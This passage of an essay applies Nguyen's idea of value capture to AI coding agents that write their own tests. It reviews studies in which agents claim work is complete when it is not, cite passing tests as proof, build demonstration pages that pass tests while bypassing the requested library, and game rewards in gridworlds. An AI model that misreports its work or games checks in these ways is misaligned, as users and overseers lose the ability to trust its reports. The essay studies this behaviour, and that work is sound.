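Whether the rule is external depends on what counts as one agent. If the agent is the model together with its harness, both sessions belong to it and the rule is its own. If each session is a separate agent, the rule came from a different agent. Neither way of counting is obviously right, because both sessions use the same weights but the later one lacks the context that contained the reasons for the rule.

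People also receive instructions from their earlier selves. *Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, an unsigned essay, borrows the economic terms "principal", who sets a goal, and "agent", who carries it out, and points out that both may be the same person at different times. The essay argues that a Fitbit owner did reflect on her values when she decided to buy the device, but chose to reflect only once. If that is right, one session could reflect for all later ones, and the saved rule would remain the AI agent's own considered policy. But the essay also recommends that the owner check periodically that her original reasoning still holds. The novelist can do this as long as she remembers why she chose 1,000 words, while a session that finds only the rule, without the reasons for it, cannot.

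This reply risks proving too much. The novelist made her morning rule on some earlier day, and if that made the rule external, everyone who kept a resolution would be obeying an outsider. Nguyen himself, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, holds that settled policies help people act coherently over time, and he gives as an example his own policy of exercising every day until a warm, cheerful feeling arrives. So the passage of time alone can't make a criterion external. More plausibly, a criterion becomes external when its reasons are lost. If a note reads "unit tests are enough here because this module has no visual part", a later session can question the policy. A note that reads only "done when tests pass" is closer to an off-the-shelf value because it omits the reason.

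A criterion from another copy of the agent raises similar issues. Two copies have the same weights, so the copy that receives the criterion might well have written something similar, and the criterion is less foreign to it than a ranking is to an applicant. This changes when one copy writes criteria for many others that cannot see its context. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, each the area needed to support an average family. A hide of fertile valley was smaller than a hide of poor land, so only people who knew the land could apply the measure. Distant administrators needed something like the acre, which anyone can measure but which does not show how many people the land will feed.

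A system of many copies is under the same pressure. "The library should feel natural to an Angular programmer" is like the hide, because applying it takes knowledge of the project, while "All 40 unit tests pass" is like the acre. The test cards in *The Kitchen Loop* were also like the acre, because an agent that had never seen the code had to carry them out. A copy that receives this second kind of criterion faces a larger context that presents a value in simplified form, so of all the metrics that agents write, this kind has the best claim to an external source in Nguyen's sense.

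A metric the agent wrote is no longer self-set for a copy that receives it. One could instead treat the whole system as a single group agent, since Nguyen's definition allows for groups. The system would then have written its own metric, and value swamping would be the closer match, because the metric lost its detail so that it could work across many members.

### When a proxy takes over

The Fitbit wearers who lost sight of their health did not start out with the step count as their goal. Similarly, the novelist's quota began as an aid to writing a good book, but meeting it became her goal. If a metric can capture people who began with a different goal, perhaps its origin doesn't matter, only the role it plays now.

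But the step count was external throughout. Over time, these people began to let the count, rather than their health, guide their decisions. Their stories show that controlled use can turn into dominance, which is relevant to Nguyen's third condition, but not that a private metric can become external, as the second condition would require.

A more careful version of the reply is that authors can forget why they chose their own metrics. Suppose the novelist no longer remembers why she chose 1,000 words. If asked why she does not write 700 good ones, she can only answer that 1,000 is the quota. She is now in roughly the same position as the governments that used the Human Development Index and ignored its makers' warnings, except that she once knew the reasons for her metric.

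The same thing could happen within a long coding session. An agent might write in its plan that unit tests can't check whether a user can drag a column to a new width, then hours later conclude from passing tests that the table is complete. If the plan has dropped out of its context by then, the agent is in the same position as a later session that finds a rule without the reasons for it. If the plan is still in context but has no effect, the agent is failing to use what it knows, and no outside value is involved. The reply therefore depends on the loss of reasons, as the reply about earlier sessions did. It does establish that writing a metric doesn't permanently protect the author from it.

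### Widening the definition

The remaining option is to drop the requirement that the metric come from outside the agent. Some writers already ignore where a metric comes from. Heylighen, for example, holds that people and AI agents both tend to maximize a proxy once it becomes their core objective. He imagines an AI that notices that happy people smile and adopts the number of smiling faces as its measure of success, but he doesn't distinguish this case from one in which somebody else supplies the measure.

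Neth offers the most exact argument of this kind. He worries about maximizing a fixed proxy without limit. He doesn't think a proxy is bad merely because it leaves things out, since every proxy does. Proxies let people make decisions when the full value is too complicated to measure, and pursuing one can improve matters for a while. He uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world has n features, such as happiness and beauty. True value depends on all of them, while the proxy depends on only some. Each feature uses resources and has a lowest possible level.

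In this model, maximizing the proxy drives every feature it omits to its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Using those resources on a feature the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

Whether this does any harm depends on how much the omitted features matter. Neth states two conditions:

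- **Minimal Balance:** in every state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then ends below the starting point.

His example of happiness and beauty shows the difference between Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. The best possible state has both happiness and beauty at about 3.32, for a value of 6.64, whereas counting only happiness leads to a value of 4.25. Minimal Balance therefore holds, since the result is about 2.4 below the best state wherever one starts. Actual Balance holds for the person who started at 6 and ended worse off, but not for the one who started at 4 and gained a little.

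The model doesn't include who wrote the proxy, so a test suite from the agent would lead to the same losses as an identical one from the user. This seems to support widening the definition to include self-set metrics. Neth presents his results as an explanation of why value capture is often bad, and that explanation applies equally well to self-set metrics.

However, the proof assumes that more of each measured feature always raises the proxy. The novelist's quota doesn't fit this assumption, because once she has her 1,000 words, she gains nothing by writing more and could spend the afternoon on revision. A suite of pass-or-fail tests also has a ceiling. An agent that has passed all of its tests can improve the untested parts of a library without lowering its score, so if it stops after passing the tests, the theorem does not explain why. The model fits open-ended metrics better, such as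 a loading time that an agent can always reduce a little further.

Neth also discusses the remedies of changing the proxy as it begins to fail and stopping once true value falls. Both require a way to tell whether things are getting better or worse, which he thinks is hard for people and machines alike. Authorship could matter here, because whoever writes a metric can change it, while someone given a metric often can't. The model doesn't include this difference, so it provides weak evidence that authorship is unimportant.

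Widening the definition also faces a more basic objection. If value capture means that a metric from any source dominates an agent's reasoning, then a dominant self-set metric counts as value capture by definition, and we learn nothing new about the agent by calling it that. Neth's results can't supply that missing information, because they concern how much value a proxy loses, and an agent can lose value through a badly chosen metric without being captured by it.

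Extending the term "value capture" to self-set metrics would be more than a stipulation if they affected agents the same way outside metrics do. An experimenter could give agents identical test suites with the same gap, tell half of them that they had written the tests in an earlier session and the other half that the user had supplied them, and then reveal the gap. If both groups kept following the tests equally often, the supposed source would make little difference to the metric's dominance, and using one term for both cases would reflect a real similarity. If the agents who believed they had written the tests repaired them while the others deferred to theirs, Nguyen's requirement that the metric be external would reflect an important difference.

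Using the same name for both cases would still obscure a practical difference. A Fitbit wearer who realizes that steps have replaced health as her goal can't make the device count anything else, so she has to give its count less weight or stop wearing it. The novelist can keep her daily quota and change what it measures, for instance by counting the pages she cuts.

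## Does the metric dominate? Evidence from agents that test their own code

A metric captures an agent only if it comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning, no matter who wrote the metric. A coding agent dominated by its own tests would stop once they passed, even if the request named something they did not check. It would repair the faults the tests caught and leave others that it knew about. Its final report would call the work complete because the tests had passed.

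If the metric dominates, we should also expect an agent whose tests fail to keep working until they pass, or to alter them, even when the failure has nothing to do with the request.

An agent that stops when its tests pass and fixes the bugs they catch is doing what a careful programmer with good tests would do, so this behavior doesn't by itself show that the metric dominates. The informative cases are those where the test results are wrong about whether the code does what the user asked, and the agent has some sign of this.

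### How much a passing test is worth

FeatureArc, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, shows how often an agent's code works when its tests pass. Each of its 73 tasks follows one feature of a real program as it grows over two to ten stages, with 263 stages in all. In one task, the first stage adds a command that starts a run, the second adds one that also waits for the run to finish, and the third lets the feature accept files.

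Ten agents took part, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent received the specification for one stage at a time, worked on the code it had left from the stage before, and decided when to move on. Hidden tests then checked the stage, but the agent never learned the result, so it had only its own checks to rely on. The researchers did not undo failed work. Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6 percent of first stages but completing only 49.3 percent of whole features.

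The agent's last test run passed in 73.8 percent of stages. That run could include tests already in the project, so the agents chose this metric but did not always write the tests themselves. In stages where the last run passed, the hidden tests of new behaviour passed 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.4 percent across all stages.

A passing run of the agent's own tests was weak evidence that a stage had succeeded. The odds of success were about 1.02 over all stages (50.4 to 49.6) and about 1.11 after a passing run (52.7 to 47.3), so a passing run multiplied the odds by about 1.1. Someone who gave a stage an even chance of success should raise that to only about 52 percent after seeing the agent's tests pass. A failing run was also weak evidence, since 45.2 percent of the stages that ended with one still passed the hidden tests.

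Differences in difficulty between tasks don't explain this. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, 52.9 percent succeeded when their last test run passed and 47.9 percent when it failed. For Opus 5.5, the overall rates were 68.6 and 68.1 percent, so the result of its last test run was almost useless for predicting whether the stage was right.

The agents' tests were no less informative straight after a failed stage than before, although Wang and colleagues describe them as least reliable there. Of the 713 stages that followed a failure and ended on a passing run, 24.5 percent passed the hidden tests, compared with 22.6 percent of all stages that followed a failure. A passing run therefore again multiplied the odds of success by about 1.1. The agents were building on broken code, and their tests rarely revealed it.

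These agents relied on weak tests, whatever made the tests weak. This does not show that the metric dominated, because an agent trying to build a working feature will also stop too early if it overrates its tests.

### Whether a passing test ends the work

Wang and colleagues write that agents stop when their own tests pass. *ExecCritic* (2026), which proposes having one agent write the tests and another repair the code, describes the same pattern, in which the test runs, the patch passes, and the agent concludes that the issue is resolved although the bug remains. A stage that ends on a passing run is consistent with this description, but also with an agent that saw its tests pass, went on to check other things, and stopped later for another reason.

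Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, examined what agents do after tests pass and before they stop working. They analysed about 6,000 recorded runs of eight openly available models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects. They looked for commands that ran a project's tests, so the agent had chosen which tests to run but may not have written them.

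In a simple harness, the researchers' main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran 18 more commands after its first passing test, mostly to run more tests, write new test scripts and tidy up. These commands made up 42 percent of the cost of those runs, yet in 80 to 87 percent of them the agent submitted the code it already had. When the researchers asked the model at the first pass whether to submit, it answered yes in only 6 to 7 percent of 439 cases. Instructing it to submit once the relevant tests passed reduced costs by only 8.4 percent.

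So a first passing test does not determine when this model stops, even when it is instructed to stop there. This is evidence against the simplest version of domination, but it would be stronger if the extra commands had compared the code with the issue. Many of them were more tests, which an agent preoccupied with tests might well run repeatedly. Yang and colleagues also studied only open models, with extended reasoning turned off where possible, so larger commercial agents may behave differently.

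Much of the test code that agents write doesn't produce a score. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined test files from five models on the same benchmark. They counted assertions, which fail if a result doesn't meet a condition, and print statements, which only display a value. All five models wrote more prints than assertions. In the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved with test files, it wrote an average of about 5 assertions and 20 prints. Because a print statement has no pass condition, the agent needs some idea of the right value to judge the one displayed.

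The researchers also changed the instructions about testing. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files by default. When told to, it wrote them in 466 of the 488 tasks where it had previously written none. The total number of tasks it solved stayed at 359, with 27 newly solved and 27 no longer solved. When told not to write new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

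If the agents' own tests determined what they repaired, adding or removing those tests would probably have changed the results more. But the agents could still run existing tests and quick checks that they never saved to a file. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the data are also compatible with a loss of about six percentage points. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that newly written test files determine most outcomes, but it does not show how the agents used the ones they wrote.

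### Errors that agents notice and failures they dismiss

FeatureArc contains cases that come closer to a conflict between the tests and the task. When an agent began a stage after a failed one, its code contained an error that the hidden tests had found, but nobody told the agent about it. Three language models read the logs and labelled whether the agent noticed the error. By their labels, the agent never noticed it in 94.9 percent of these stages.

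The unnoticed errors are not direct evidence that the metric dominates, because an agent can't rank its tests above a fault it hasn't seen. They could result from such dominance if the agent had stopped looking at anything except its tests, but they could equally be ordinary oversights. Opus 5.5, for instance, spent 15.0 percent of its tool calls on testing after a failed stage and 15.3 percent after a passed one, as one would expect if nothing had alerted it to the failure.

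*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) reports a similar gap between finding faults and repairing them. In a preregistered replication, 16 programs each failed under seven changes to AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The programs' own checks missed 95 percent of these 112 failures. Yet the first study had produced a working repair for every program that failed under the same changes. A missed fault is therefore poor evidence that the agent couldn't or wouldn't have fixed it.

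In FeatureArc, the agents noticed an earlier error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. They had already finished the earlier stage, and nobody had told them that it had failed. An agent that cared only about passing its current tests would have no reason to reopen old code unless the error made those tests fail. The repairs are therefore evidence that the test score does not dominate.

How strongly they count as evidence depends on how the agents found the errors. The published figures don't separate errors that a failing test exposed, where a repair would also have improved the score, from errors an agent came across while reading its code. The agents left the error in place in the other 16 stages, but an agent that knew about an old error usually fixed it.

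The agents' treatment of failing tests is also evidence against domination. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing run, the agents dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present. For example, an agent adding file uploads might find that a test of the login page fails, report that the page was already broken, and finish the stage. If the score dominated its reasoning, the agent would fix the login page or edit the test until everything passed. The agent instead judges the result by its idea of what the task includes, and so treats the score as information it can overrule.

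But these agents rarely checked whether they were right to dismiss a failing test. The obvious check is to run the same test on the code as it stood at the start of the stage, because if it fails there too, the agent's changes did not cause the failure. The agents did this in only 23 of the 321 cases, or about 7 percent. A person who is in control of how they use a step count has some way of telling when the count is misleading. An agent that dismisses a failing test on a guess isn't dominated by the test, but it isn't using the test with much control either.

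Some dismissals may well have been correct, since 45.2 percent of stages with a failing last run passed the hidden tests. In other cases, the metric may have dominated in a narrower way, with the agent treating its own new tests as the real standard and dismissing failures in the project's older ones. The overall counts can't rule this out because they don't distinguish between failures in the two sets of tests. An investigator would need to search the logs of individual stages for agents that dismissed failures in tests they had written themselves.

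The labels behind these counts seem reliable enough to support the broad pattern. One of the three models that labelled the logs, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the ten agents studied, which could bias its labels, but the reported labels follow the majority of the three. Wang, the first author, also labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with them on 56 of 60 judgments about whether an agent had noticed an earlier error.

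### What agents claim when they finish

Coding agents often claim more than they have done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports from real conversations with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. It also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and found that 69 percent overstated the success of the work.

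In one conversation, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and, without confirming that it worked, said the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The new code discarded every database command it was meant to run because each one began with a comment.

Such claims would be good evidence of domination if they appeared mainly when a metric had been satisfied. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, includes a case in which an agent claimed success despite a failing result on its metric. The agent, which used the model Qwen3.6, called its web-research program complete and validated, with every citation leading to its source. One round earlier, a judge had told it that none of the citations matched.

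In the same study, the record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This looks like a general tendency to announce success, which passing tests may encourage but don't have to cause. A false claim of completion is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the metric dominates. Stronger evidence would be a report that cites a passing test as proof of something the test could not check.

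### When the researchers supplied the tests

*Building to the Test*, the study behind the table case, contains reports of that kind. Ma and colleagues used two agents in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. They ran each agent three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total.

In one condition, the agents had no access to the 222 hidden tests. In another, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. The instructions for this condition described the tests as an aid to development and "not as the goal". In the last condition, the instructions omitted this warning and told the agents to finish when they had passed the tests and covered the task's requirements. In all 18 runs, the task description specified reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos".

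Tests that click and drag in a browser need a page to act on, so agents that used them had to build a demonstration page. A good page would import the library and show it working, but the tests would also pass if an agent wrote the sorting code directly into the page. To find out which had happened, the researchers traced four parts of each table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The table below gives the number of tests passed in each run and, in brackets, how many of the four parts the page handled without the library.

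| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 177 (0), 165 (0), 189 (0) | 148 (0), 166 (0), 173 (0) |
| Access, with the warning | 222 (0), 222 (0), 222 (0) | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 (0)* |
| Access, without the warning | 222 (0), 222 (1), 222 (3) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

*In this run, the agent never ran the tests and built no demonstration page.

The agents without access to the supplied tests wrote between one and eleven files of unit tests per run and delivered real but incomplete libraries. In seven of the eleven runs where agents used the supplied tests, the page bypassed at least one part of the library. This happened in all five of GPT-5.5's runs, with or without the warning, and in two of Opus 4.7's six, both without the warning.

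The researchers confirmed their tracing by replacing the code for individual library parts with code that did nothing, then rerunning the tests for each part. When they disabled column resizing in the library from one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the page could not have been using the library to resize columns. After the same change to an Opus 4.7 library that the page did use, only 17 of the 29 passed. The researchers disabled all 12 existing library parts that their tracing had marked as unused, and no test result changed. For comparison, they disabled three parts marked as used, and tests failed each time.

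Some of the seven runs were worse for the user than others. In four of them, the library contained working, or at least complete, parts that the page never called. Another programmer could import these parts but could not tell from the perfect score whether they worked. In the other three runs, the library lacked one or more parts. One GPT-5.5 agent delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library.

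Several of these agents nevertheless reported a finished library. The agent that had written the single file listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" among its achievements and said that all 222 tests had passed, although 221 passed in the researchers' own scoring. Another GPT-5.5 agent said it had implemented the component library and cited the tests as validation, but its library had no code for selecting rows, sorting or resizing. The tests could not support these claims because they never checked whether the behaviour came from the library.

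Access to the tests affected other parts of the work too. All three Opus 4.7 libraries built without access included the file that Angular programmers need to publish a library, but none of the six built with access did. No agent with access wrote its own unit tests, so in this study the supplied metric took the place of self-set ones. With access, the Opus 4.7 agents also worked for 65 to 221 minutes, compared with roughly 17 to 27 minutes without it, and ran the tests 35 to 114 times per run. They evidently kept going until the score was perfect, as one would expect if they used the score to decide when to stop.

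### Whether this is application capture

The two GPT-5.5 reports look like application capture, in which an agent states its old value but judges success by the metric. In both, the agent named the library the user had requested and cited the test results as evidence that it was finished. The agents also had a clear sign that code could pass the tests without meeting the request, because the request ruled out a demonstration in place of a library and the tests did not check for this.

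The agents' own notes support the same conclusion, but they are less reliable evidence. One GPT-5.5 agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked three of the four parts. But an Opus 4.7 agent wrote similar plans to match the test names exactly and find the minimum that the tests required, and its library was intact, so an agent can plan its work around tests and still fulfill the request.

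A correct library would have passed all 222 tests, and four of the Opus 4.7 runs produced both a correct library and a perfect score. For this reason, Ma and colleagues distinguish "building to the test" from reward hacking, which they associate with exploiting a flawed or leaky measure. Their tests set no false target, and the agents could not read the test code. If reward hacking instead covers any high score reached by means that don't serve the aim, the seven runs count. We can't tell from either label whether the score dominated the agents' reasoning.

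Ma and colleagues consider two explanations of their own. The agents may have known that the page was no substitute for a library and taken the shortcut anyway, which would be a failure of integrity, or they may not have recognised the difference, which would be a failure of competence. The notes about what the harness could observe favour the first explanation. The confident closing reports favour the second, since they suggest that the agents did not see the gap between the library they described and the code they had written. Application capture is compatible with either explanation, provided the tests had become the agent's working standard of success. But if an agent didn't understand how a library differs from a demonstration, it had no fuller standard for the tests to replace.

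Keyboard navigation does not fit a simple account in which the metric dominates. In ten of the eleven runs where agents used the tests, the page took keyboard navigation from the library, even when it bypassed the library for everything else. The tests did not treat keyboard navigation differently from the other behaviours. The researchers suggest that the original React code may explain the difference, because it packages keyboard navigation in a different form from selection and sorting. If so, the structure of the code, and not only the score, influenced where agents put each behaviour.

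The comparison between conditions also cannot separate the effect of access to the tests from the effect of having to write a demonstration page for them to run on. Either could have drawn code away from the library. No agent without access delivered a page that the tests could run on, so the researchers wrote those pages and connected them to the libraries. These runs could therefore hardly have shown behaviour moving from a library into an agent's page.

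The study is also very small, with two agents, one task and three runs per condition. Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is, but argue that one well-controlled case can show that it happens. That is a fair defence of the main finding, that agents can earn a near-perfect score while leaving part of the requested library unused or unbuilt. It gives much less support to the reported differences between the two models or between the two sets of instructions.

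Even if the seven runs are application capture, the agents did not set the metric themselves. The researchers wrote the tests and the agents used them unchanged, which easily meets Nguyen's requirement of an outside source. Only the runs without access involve self-set metrics, and they provide much weaker evidence. Those agents stopped with 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours missing, but the libraries were real, and there is no sign that the agents' unit tests had pulled the work away from what the user wanted.

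A further experiment could test whether self-written tests have the same effect. The researchers could withhold their own tests and have one group of agents build a demonstration page and write browser tests for it, while another group builds the page without writing browser tests. If agents moved behaviour out of the library only when they had browser tests to pass, the self-set metric would have had the same effect as the supplied one appears to have had. If both groups moved it, the page itself would be the likelier cause, and the seven runs would be weaker evidence that any metric had dominated.

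## Ruling out a poor metric, a misread task and a trained habit

An agent may stop working once it passes a bad test even if the test has not replaced the original goal in its reasoning. It may be unable to write a better test. It may have misread the request and written careful tests for the wrong thing. Training may have rewarded it for passing visible tests so often that it now stops out of habit when they pass. Or it may know the work is incomplete and either stop to save effort or misreport the result.

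These explanations can combine, since an agent that saves effort also tends to write weaker tests. They differ mainly in what they predict the agent will do once it learns what its tests missed.

### How good agents' own tests are

Researchers often measure how well a test suite detects faults by making many copies of a working program and breaking each copy in one small way. Suppose a shop's program gives a discount on orders of more than ten items, and a broken copy gives it on orders of ten or more. A suite that tests only orders of three and twenty items passes on both versions and misses the fault. The suite's mutation score is the share of broken copies on which at least one test fails.

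*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 165 open-source command-line programs. Agents received a detailed written specification and had to write a complete test suite without seeing the program. Each program had an average of 74 broken copies, each violating one requirement. The researchers kept only broken copies that an existing reference suite detected, so a perfect score was possible.

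The four best of the six agents wrote suites in which 88 to 96 percent of the tests were valid, meaning they passed on the correct program. But their suites detected only 38 to 56 percent of the faults. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's suite missed a fault that made a search command ignore the second of two files, because the relevant test gave the command only one file.

The agents had mostly understood the specifications. When the same four agents wrote programs from them, the programs passed 86 to 93 percent of the reference tests. An agent with a low mutation score may still be able to do better. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 31 percent with little reasoning to 47 percent with much more, at about five times the cost. Some of the weakness therefore comes from limited effort, although GPT-5.6 Sol missed more than half of the faults even with more reasoning.

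Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that agents' tests also reject correct code. Four models wrote test suites from specifications of changes to Python projects, and the researchers ran each suite on the developers' correct version. Depending on the model, only 30 to 56 percent of suites accepted it. This is compatible with the 88 to 96 percent in *TestSuiteBench* because that figure counts single tests, and one invalid test makes a whole suite reject correct code. If each test had a 96 percent chance of being valid, independently of the others, a suite of 20 tests would accept correct code only 44 percent of the time. Between 11 and 24 percent of the suites in BOBA also failed to run. False alarms like these give agents some reason to dismiss failing tests, as the agents in *FeatureArc* usually did.

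Agents look better when compared with human authors. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the human-written tests from 240 projects and had three coding agents write new ones. The agents' suites detected 72 to 82 percent of planted faults, while the human suites had detected 62.5 percent. The agents led by an average of 15 percentage points, but by less on larger projects, where the agent Codex did about as well as the human authors. Some of the lead came from the number of tests, since Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many as the humans had.

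GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were tested in both *TestSuiteBench* and this comparison, so the choice of models doesn't explain why the results differ. GPT-5.6 Sol detected 38 percent of the faults in *TestSuiteBench* and 72 percent in this comparison. The faults were different. Pasternak and colleagues used simple automatic edits, such as swapping a plus for a minus, which can affect many tests at once. Most faults in *TestSuiteBench* affected only one test in the reference suite.

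Pasternak and colleagues also let the agents read and run the code they were testing. Running it probably mattered little, because when Egashira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the finished program to run, its mutation score rose only from 37.7 to 38.1 percent. The simpler faults and being able to read the source code more likely explain the higher scores. The human suites were also a modest standard, since they missed more than a third of the faults.

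An agent testing its own new code may write a test that records what the code does. If the code is wrong, the test will still pass. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol and found unsound expectations in the tests from 75 of them. Some of these tests preserved behaviour that the agent had recognised as an error.

In Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment, ten models submitted about 55,000 changes, and 8.6 percent of these failed hidden tests of both the new behaviour and behaviour that had worked before. The failure rate was almost the same, 8.3 percent, among changes that the agent submitted after its own test run had passed. A poor metric is therefore a serious alternative explanation to value capture when an agent stops too early. If a poor metric is the cause, an agent that learns of a fault should repair the work and try to test for that fault, though the new test may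 also be weak.

### When the agent misreads the request

A misreading can leave signs in an agent's reasoning as well as in its code. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests on the same project, each in a new conversation. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three decorators, which are labels that a programmer places above a function. Each could register a command on its own. The next request was for the decorators to work together on a single function.

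GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for older behaviour to protect. It found that the decorators were new, concluded that it had nothing to preserve, and rewrote two of them so that they no longer worked alone. It then reported that the work was complete and 41 application tests passed, but two hidden tests from the earlier request failed.

This agent had looked beyond its tests to consider what the user might need, but it misjudged what the request allowed. Four other models broke the same two tests and five did not, so the request seems to have been easy to misread.

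When two models both failed in a chain of requests, their first failures were at the same request 45 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent if the positions had been unrelated. Agents that each write their own tests would be unlikely to coincide so often unless something in the requests caused the failures. The cause could be wording that is easy to misread, but it could also be the difficulty of the requests.

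A more direct check is to state the goal and see whether the failure disappears. Çağatan and Zhao did this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), using a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. Several of these environments have both a reward that the agent can see and a hidden score for what the designers want. The researchers' prompts gave the agent the grid and the available moves but not the goal.

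In the Boat Race environment, the agent earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles around a circuit, and the designers want it to complete laps. In one run, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off the same arrow tile, even after noting that it had been going back and forth. Nobody had told the agent about laps, so this may not be a case of an agent putting a metric ahead of its goal, though it looks like one.

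Çağatan and Zhao then told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its average hidden score rose from −9 to 22. The related model Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before it acts, scored 48 without the instruction. The researchers conclude that missing instructions are not the main cause of the failure. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, and weaker planning could account for the rest. Before the instruction, the Instruct model's visible reward was only −20, so it did poorly on that metric too.

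In an environment called Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini's average visible reward (28) did exceed its average hidden score (13). The model took a short path through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present. Since the prompt did not describe the safety rules, this result could also mean that the model did not know what the designers wanted.

Misreading a task can even make an agent look better than it is. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well in an environment that tests whether agents resist interruption, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect.

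None of these agents set its own reward, so the study provides evidence about misreading rather than self-set metrics. If an agent fails because it misread the task, its description of the goal should be wrong or incomplete before it writes any tests. Stating the missing requirement plainly should then correct both the tests and the work.

### When stopping at a passing test is a habit

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) argue that training teaches coding agents to treat a job as finished once their code runs. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, stock and staff. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote scripts to handle the company's orders and leave requests. The agents almost always reported success, including when they had broken the company's rules. In one task, an agent scheduled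 an employee's days off separately, although the rules required them to be consecutive.

Odoo immediately returns an error if a script contains a wrong field name, but it accepts a split holiday. The researchers suggest that training has a similar imbalance. Agents get frequent, clear feedback on whether code runs and tests pass, and they learn to treat these signals as success in the task.

The argument is plausible, but Ivanov and colleagues did not test it. An agent without that habit might also have reported success, because nothing in Odoo indicated that it had broken a rule. Comparing the same model before and after training on code would help test the argument. If the researchers are right, false reports of success should become more common after the training, even though Odoo gives the same feedback both times.

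Çağatan and Zhao come closer to observing a habit as it forms. They trained small Qwen models on the visible reward in the gridworlds. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models being competent enough early on to find a rewarding routine and settle into it before discovering the better one.

This shows how training on a score can instil a routine, but not that the model would apply the routine to a metric it later wrote for itself. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that shortcuts learned in training spread to other tasks, but it is an inference that they would also spread to self-set metrics. Nor do all models habitually stop at the first passing test, since the open model that Yang and colleagues studied usually kept working after its first pass.

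A habit could lead to capture if it lets a metric come to dominate an agent that has a fuller aim, much as some Fitbit wearers gradually forgot about their health. Telling the agent about a fault after its tests pass should show whether it has only the habit or has been captured. If passing tests are only a cue to stop, the agent should return to the job. A captured agent treats passing as success, so it can acknowledge the fault and still consider the job done.

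A strong habit might also survive the interruption. To check, an experimenter could replace the tests with a written checklist that has the same gap. A habit formed around test results should weaken when the metric is unfamiliar, while capture should persist if the agent has adopted the checklist as its standard.

### When the agent knows that the work is incomplete

Some agents act against a requirement that they seem to understand. One task in the Odoo company allowed orders only from American suppliers. According to Ivanov and colleagues, the agent understood this rule. But its code selected suppliers whose names contained words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst", even though the database had a field for each supplier's country.

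Cuadron and Gupta found a related pattern in a sample of 300 failed submissions from five models. In at least 43, a test that later failed in the hidden grading had appeared in the agent's own test output, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure.

In both cases, the agent had the information it needed, but it may have believed that the names were a good enough guide or that the failing test was unrelated to its change. Asking the agent whether its shortcut is what the user wants would give better evidence. If it says no, it can apply the user's standard to its own work, so it is less likely that it misread the task or couldn't see how its shortcut fell short.

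Such an admission would still fit both application capture and dishonesty. Nguyen's academic speaks of truth but judges his articles by their citations, and he sincerely feels that a highly cited paper has succeeded. A dishonest colleague could say the same things and write the same papers while knowing the papers are poor and hoping nobody will notice. She still judges papers by their truth but acts against that judgment.

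An agent that describes the user's aim correctly and then delivers something else could be captured or dishonest, and its description of the aim can't show which. Its assessment of its own finished work is more useful, especially if the experimenter asks for it twice, once normally and once after announcing an independent check. A captured agent should give the same favourable assessment both times, while a dishonest one should become more candid, or go back and finish the work, when it expects to be checked.

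However, this comparison is limited because agents are poor judges of finished code. When Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review implementations without saying which model wrote each one, three GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong implementations but only 37 to 52 percent of other models' wrong ones. An agent may therefore approve its own code because it misses the same errors in review that it missed while writing.

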